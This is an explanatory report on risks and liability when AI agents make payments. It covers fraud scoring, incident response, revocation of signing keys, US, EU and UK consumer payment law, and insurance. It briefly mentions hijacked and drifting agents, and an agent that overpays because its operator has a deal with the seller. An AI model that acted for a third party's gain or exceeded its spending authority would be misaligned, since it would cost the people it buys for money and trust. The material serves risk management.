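Fraud monitoring can stop a bad payment before it settles. It gives each payment a risk score, and the company chooses the score at which to block the payment or ask the customer to confirm it. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also blocks more legitimate payments.

Suppose the shop's operator handles 5,000 orders a day, and five of them are bad. Each bad order that gets through costs $300, and each good order that the software blocks costs $5 in lost sales and staff time.

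| Setting | Bad orders stopped | Good orders blocked | Daily cost with 5 bad orders | Daily cost with 20 bad orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80% | 150 | $1,050 | $1,950 |
| Medium | 60% | 40 | $800 | $2,600 |
| Loose | 40% | 10 | $950 | $3,650 |

The medium setting is cheapest on a normal day, but the strict setting becomes cheapest if an attack raises the number of bad orders to 20. The operator should therefore tighten its rules as soon as it suspects an attack and relax them once the attack is over.

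Commonwealth Bank of Australia analyses more than 20 million payments a day and sends customers about 40,000 warnings, or roughly one for every 500 payments, according to Marketing-Interactive (2026). The bank says its AI models contributed to a year-on-year fall of more than 20% in customers' fraud losses. It's impossible to judge how much the warnings inconvenienced customers without knowing how many were false alarms. The figures also cover payments in general, not purchases by agents.

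Agents make monitoring harder. Banks designed their fraud controls to assume that a person was behind every session, as Digital Transactions' *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* points out. An order at 3 am might be suspicious from a person but normal from an agent. Visa's *Security and Trust* describes separate identifiers for agents' purchases, which let banks apply different rules to those purchases.

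The operator can also look for patterns that no single shop or bank would notice. One shop paying a new supplier means little, but if 30 shops pay the same new account in one morning, the operator should stop those payments and investigate, including checking for a legitimate cause such as a popular supplier changing banks.

### Containing the damage

The operator often has to act before it knows the cause. The following order limits losses first and leaves slower repairs until later:

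1. **Suspend payments.** As with the spending cap, the payment company should enforce the block. The operator then copies the logs and memory before changing anything else.
2. **Revoke credentials.** The owner and operator cancel the agent's mandates, payment tokens and access to other services. They should include every connected service, since Salesloft learned that thieves had taken further tokens eight days after it revoked the first ones.
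3. **Rotate keys.** The operator creates a new key on a clean computer, publishes the public half and removes the old one. If the intruder can still reach the signing software, they may steal the new key as well.
4. **Warn counterparties.** The wholesaler needs to know which key is unsafe, since when, and which orders to hold. The operator should phone or use another channel that the wholesaler already trusts, because fraudsters also send notices about new keys and bank accounts.
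5. **Restore a known version.** This includes the software, instructions and memory. The agent restarts with a low spending cap.

A clear diagnosis can change this order. If an impostor is using only the shop's name, suspending the real agent won't help, so the operator should warn the wholesaler first. If the agent has drifted, the operator needs to pause it and restore the old version, but the keys are still safe.

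The shop also needs a way to buy coffee in the meantime. Capital Brief reports that Commonwealth Bank's AI principles call for ways to shut down a model safely or fall back to another method, followed by an investigation of the root cause. The shop's fallback could simply be the owner phoning in the order.

### Why a revoked key may still work

After an operator removes a key from its directory, some merchants may still accept it because their software relies on a saved copy. Suppose the wholesaler's software saves the directory at 9:30 on Tuesday and checks it again every 24 hours. If the operator removes a stolen key at 10:00, the wholesaler will still accept new orders signed by the thief until 9:30 on Wednesday.

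The wholesaler could check the directory more often, but if 10,000 merchants each checked every five minutes, the operator would have to answer 120,000 requests an hour. Merchants would also depend more on the directory being online. A merchant that keeps using stored keys during an outage gives a thief more time, unless it sets a maximum age for each key. A sensible compromise is to check daily for ordinary page visits and again before any large order.

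A thief can replay a stolen signature until it expires. The operator could stop this sooner by removing the key used to make the signature, but that would also interrupt every other agent that uses the key. If the merchant accepts session tokens without rechecking the key, they keep working after the key is removed, so the merchant has to cancel them too.

The owner or operator also has to ask the payment company to cancel the agent's AP2 mandate, or wait for it to expire. The mandate names the agent's public key directly, so the payment company can still use that key to check a payment after the operator has removed it from the web directory.

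After the theft, the wholesaler also has to decide which earlier orders to trust. It should rely on its own record of when each order arrived rather than the time inside the signature, because a thief with the key can write any time there.

### What the six banks warned about

If the money can't be recovered, someone has to bear the loss. On 22 September 2026, NatWest, Bank of America, ING, ASB Bank, Capital One and Commonwealth Bank of Australia warned that agentic shopping was developing faster than industry standards and consumer protections. Their report says customers fear overspending and scams and are "not sure whether they will be protected", according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026).

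The banks identified two dangers in how agents pay. An agent might ask for a customer's card details and type them directly into a website, or it might steer the customer towards a payment method with weaker protection. The banks plan to discuss proposals with policymakers, including telling everyone involved when an agent is making a purchase, explaining more clearly how agents decide, protecting customers' data, and letting customers and merchants choose between compatible services.

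The published account describes possible harms but gives no figures for losses. The banks also have an interest in the outcome, since customers often turn to them first for a refund. Disclosing an agent's involvement, as proposed, would still help banks work out what went wrong, because a bank won't know to ask for an agent's logs if it thinks a person made the purchase.

### Who pays under current rules

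The main question in payment law is whether the customer authorised a payment. The law protects consumers most strongly, so this example assumes the owner also uses the agent to buy coffee for their home.

In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from a trade group for retail banks, sets out its limits on a consumer's liability for unauthorised payments:

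- $50 if the consumer reports the problem within two days of discovering it
- $500 if the consumer reports it later but within 60 days
- no fixed limit after that.

The bank has to prove that the consumer authorised the payment. But the limits on the consumer's liability may not apply if the consumer gave someone access to the account and that person exceeded their authority. It is unclear whether connecting an AI agent counts as giving someone access. If it does, the consumer could be liable for everything a hijacked or changed agent spends. The exception ends once the consumer tells the bank that the agent's payments are no longer authorised, which is another reason to suspend payments immediately.

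Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50. The limit doesn't apply if the person using the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority means that the cardholder's conduct gave others good reason to think that person had permission. A hijacked agent might have apparent authority because the owner connected it to the card, whereas a stranger who steals card details does not.

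In the European Union, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires banks to refund unauthorised payments, normally by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to pay up to €50 if their card was lost or stolen, or the full loss if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The bank has to show that the payment passed its security checks, and its record that the card was used isn't necessarily enough to prove the customer's consent. Customers must report a problem promptly and within 13 months, so the operator should keep its logs at least that long.

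PSD2 also lets a customer ask for a refund within eight weeks if a merchant initiated the payment, the customer didn't approve the exact amount, and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. This could apply when a customer gives an agent a general budget. However, a bank might argue that the agent approved the exact amount on the customer's behalf, and the directive doesn't specify whether software can do that.

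The law firm Pinsent Masons makes a similar point about the United Kingdom, whose payment rules largely come from PSD2. It argues that agents fit poorly with the existing rules and suggests that regulators may need to update the rules on consent and liability.

The card networks offer more protection than US law requires. Under their policies, cardholders generally aren't liable for unauthorised purchases, and their chargeback rules let a bank reverse a payment for reasons such as missing goods or processing errors. The table gives the likely result for each kind of failure, though courts haven't settled many of these questions.

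| Rules | Impostor | Hijacked agent | Agent that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulation E | Limited loss if the consumer reports it in time | Unclear, because the consumer gave the agent access | The consumer may bear the whole loss |
| US Regulation Z | At most $50 | Depends on whether the agent had apparent authority | The cardholder probably pays |
| EU payment law | Refund, usually minus at most €50 | Depends on whether the customer consented to this payment | Probably no refund, except perhaps for an unexpectedly high charge |
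| Card network policies | Usually no loss for the cardholder | Depends on whether the network treats the purchase as unauthorised | No general right to reverse a poor choice, but duplicate charges or missing goods may qualify |

A stolen key usually belongs in the "impostor" column because the thief never had the owner's permission. But the owner has to prove the theft or at least cast doubt on the bank's evidence, and a valid signature makes this harder. Who pays could therefore depend on the operator's record of key use.

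The shop itself has less protection when it buys as a business. Regulation E doesn't cover business accounts. Regulation Z's $50 liability limit generally applies to business credit cards, although a company with cards for ten or more employees can agree to accept more. Under PSD2, businesses can agree to give up some protections, but some countries treat very small firms as consumers. The owner should read the bank's terms before connecting an agent to the shop's account.

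New payment methods may offer even less protection. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents may choose cheaper payment systems, including cryptocurrency, that lack the card networks' protections. An operator can prevent this by restricting the agent to payment methods the owner has approved.

### Who should bear the loss

One view is that the owner should cover the loss, because the owner chose to use the agent and benefits from it. Being liable would give owners a reason to set tight limits and check the accounts. But owners can't inspect the harness or repair a plug-in, and they might reasonably stop using agents if one hidden flaw could cost them thousands of dollars.

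The operator has more control because it chooses the model, protects the keys, tests updates and keeps the logs. If it has to pay for hijackings and drift, it has a strong reason to prevent them. But it may also refuse risky customers or raise its prices, and a small operator may be unable to pay after a large attack. One participant at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium suggested licensing AI providers and requiring surety bonds, which would pay customers if a provider couldn't. Others worried about the burden on start-ups. For comparison, a money transfer company may need more than $1 million and two years to get licences in 49 US states.

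Operator liability would also address a conflict of interest. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent that finds an item for $425 but buys it for $450 because its operator has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would breach a duty of loyalty, which software may not owe.

A third possibility is to hold the model's developer responsible. UK Finance wants policymakers to consider this for technology companies, for example when criminals use their models for fraud. Liability would give developers more reason to make models resist prompt injection. But a developer can't control how thousands of operators build their agents, and would have to pay for failures that a simple spending limit could have prevented. The developer might respond by refusing to let small operators use its models for payments.

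Product liability law offers limited help so far. The EU's new rules treat software as a product if a company puts it on the market after 9 December 2026, but they don't cover purely financial losses. In the United States, the Consumer Bankers Association notes that small claims are hard to pursue because of legal costs and compulsory arbitration, which often prevents customers from suing as a group.

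The merchant is the fourth candidate to bear the loss. IXOPAY, a payment software company, argues that merchants bear the risk by default until banks can verify an agent's identity and authority. Under the usual card rules, a successful 3-D Secure check moves the cost of fraud from the merchant to the cardholder's bank. Mastercard advises merchants to skip this check for verified agents, but they should first find out whether they would lose that protection. Making merchants liable encourages them to question unusual orders, but it could also lead them to block all agents.

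Splitting every loss equally can remove the operator's reason to prevent losses, even if the split seems fair. Suppose the operator could spend $5 per shop to prevent $12 in losses. It would do so if it bore the whole loss, but if the loss were split three ways, it would save only $4 and might not spend the $5.

A better rule would make each party pay for failures it could have prevented at reasonable cost. The operator would pay for poor key storage or an untested update, the merchant for accepting an invalid signature, and the owner for ignoring a clear warning. Missing records should count against whoever was supposed to keep them, because otherwise an operator could avoid liability by deleting its logs.

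### Insurance

A business's crime insurance policy may cover theft by hackers, and sometimes also payments by an employee tricked by a fraudster. An AI agent isn't an employee, so the owner should ask the insurer to confirm in writing whether the policy covers payments by a tricked agent.

Drift is harder to insure than spoofing or compromise because there may be no crime. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. An operator would need good test results from before the loss to show that its agent had deteriorated. Other insurers are moving away from these risks. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk that excludes generative AI from general liability policies.

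Payment companies can also build protection into their services. American Express introduced purchase protection for agents in April 2026, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. Customers should check whether such schemes cover an agent's mistakes as well as fraud, and whether the agent has to be registered.

Many losses at once are a particular problem for insurers. If a bad update makes the agents of 1,000 shops each waste $500 in a day, the total loss is $500,000. A policy that pays at most $250,000 could compensate the operator's customers for only half of that, so the operator should compare the policy's limit with the most that all its agents could lose before someone stops them.
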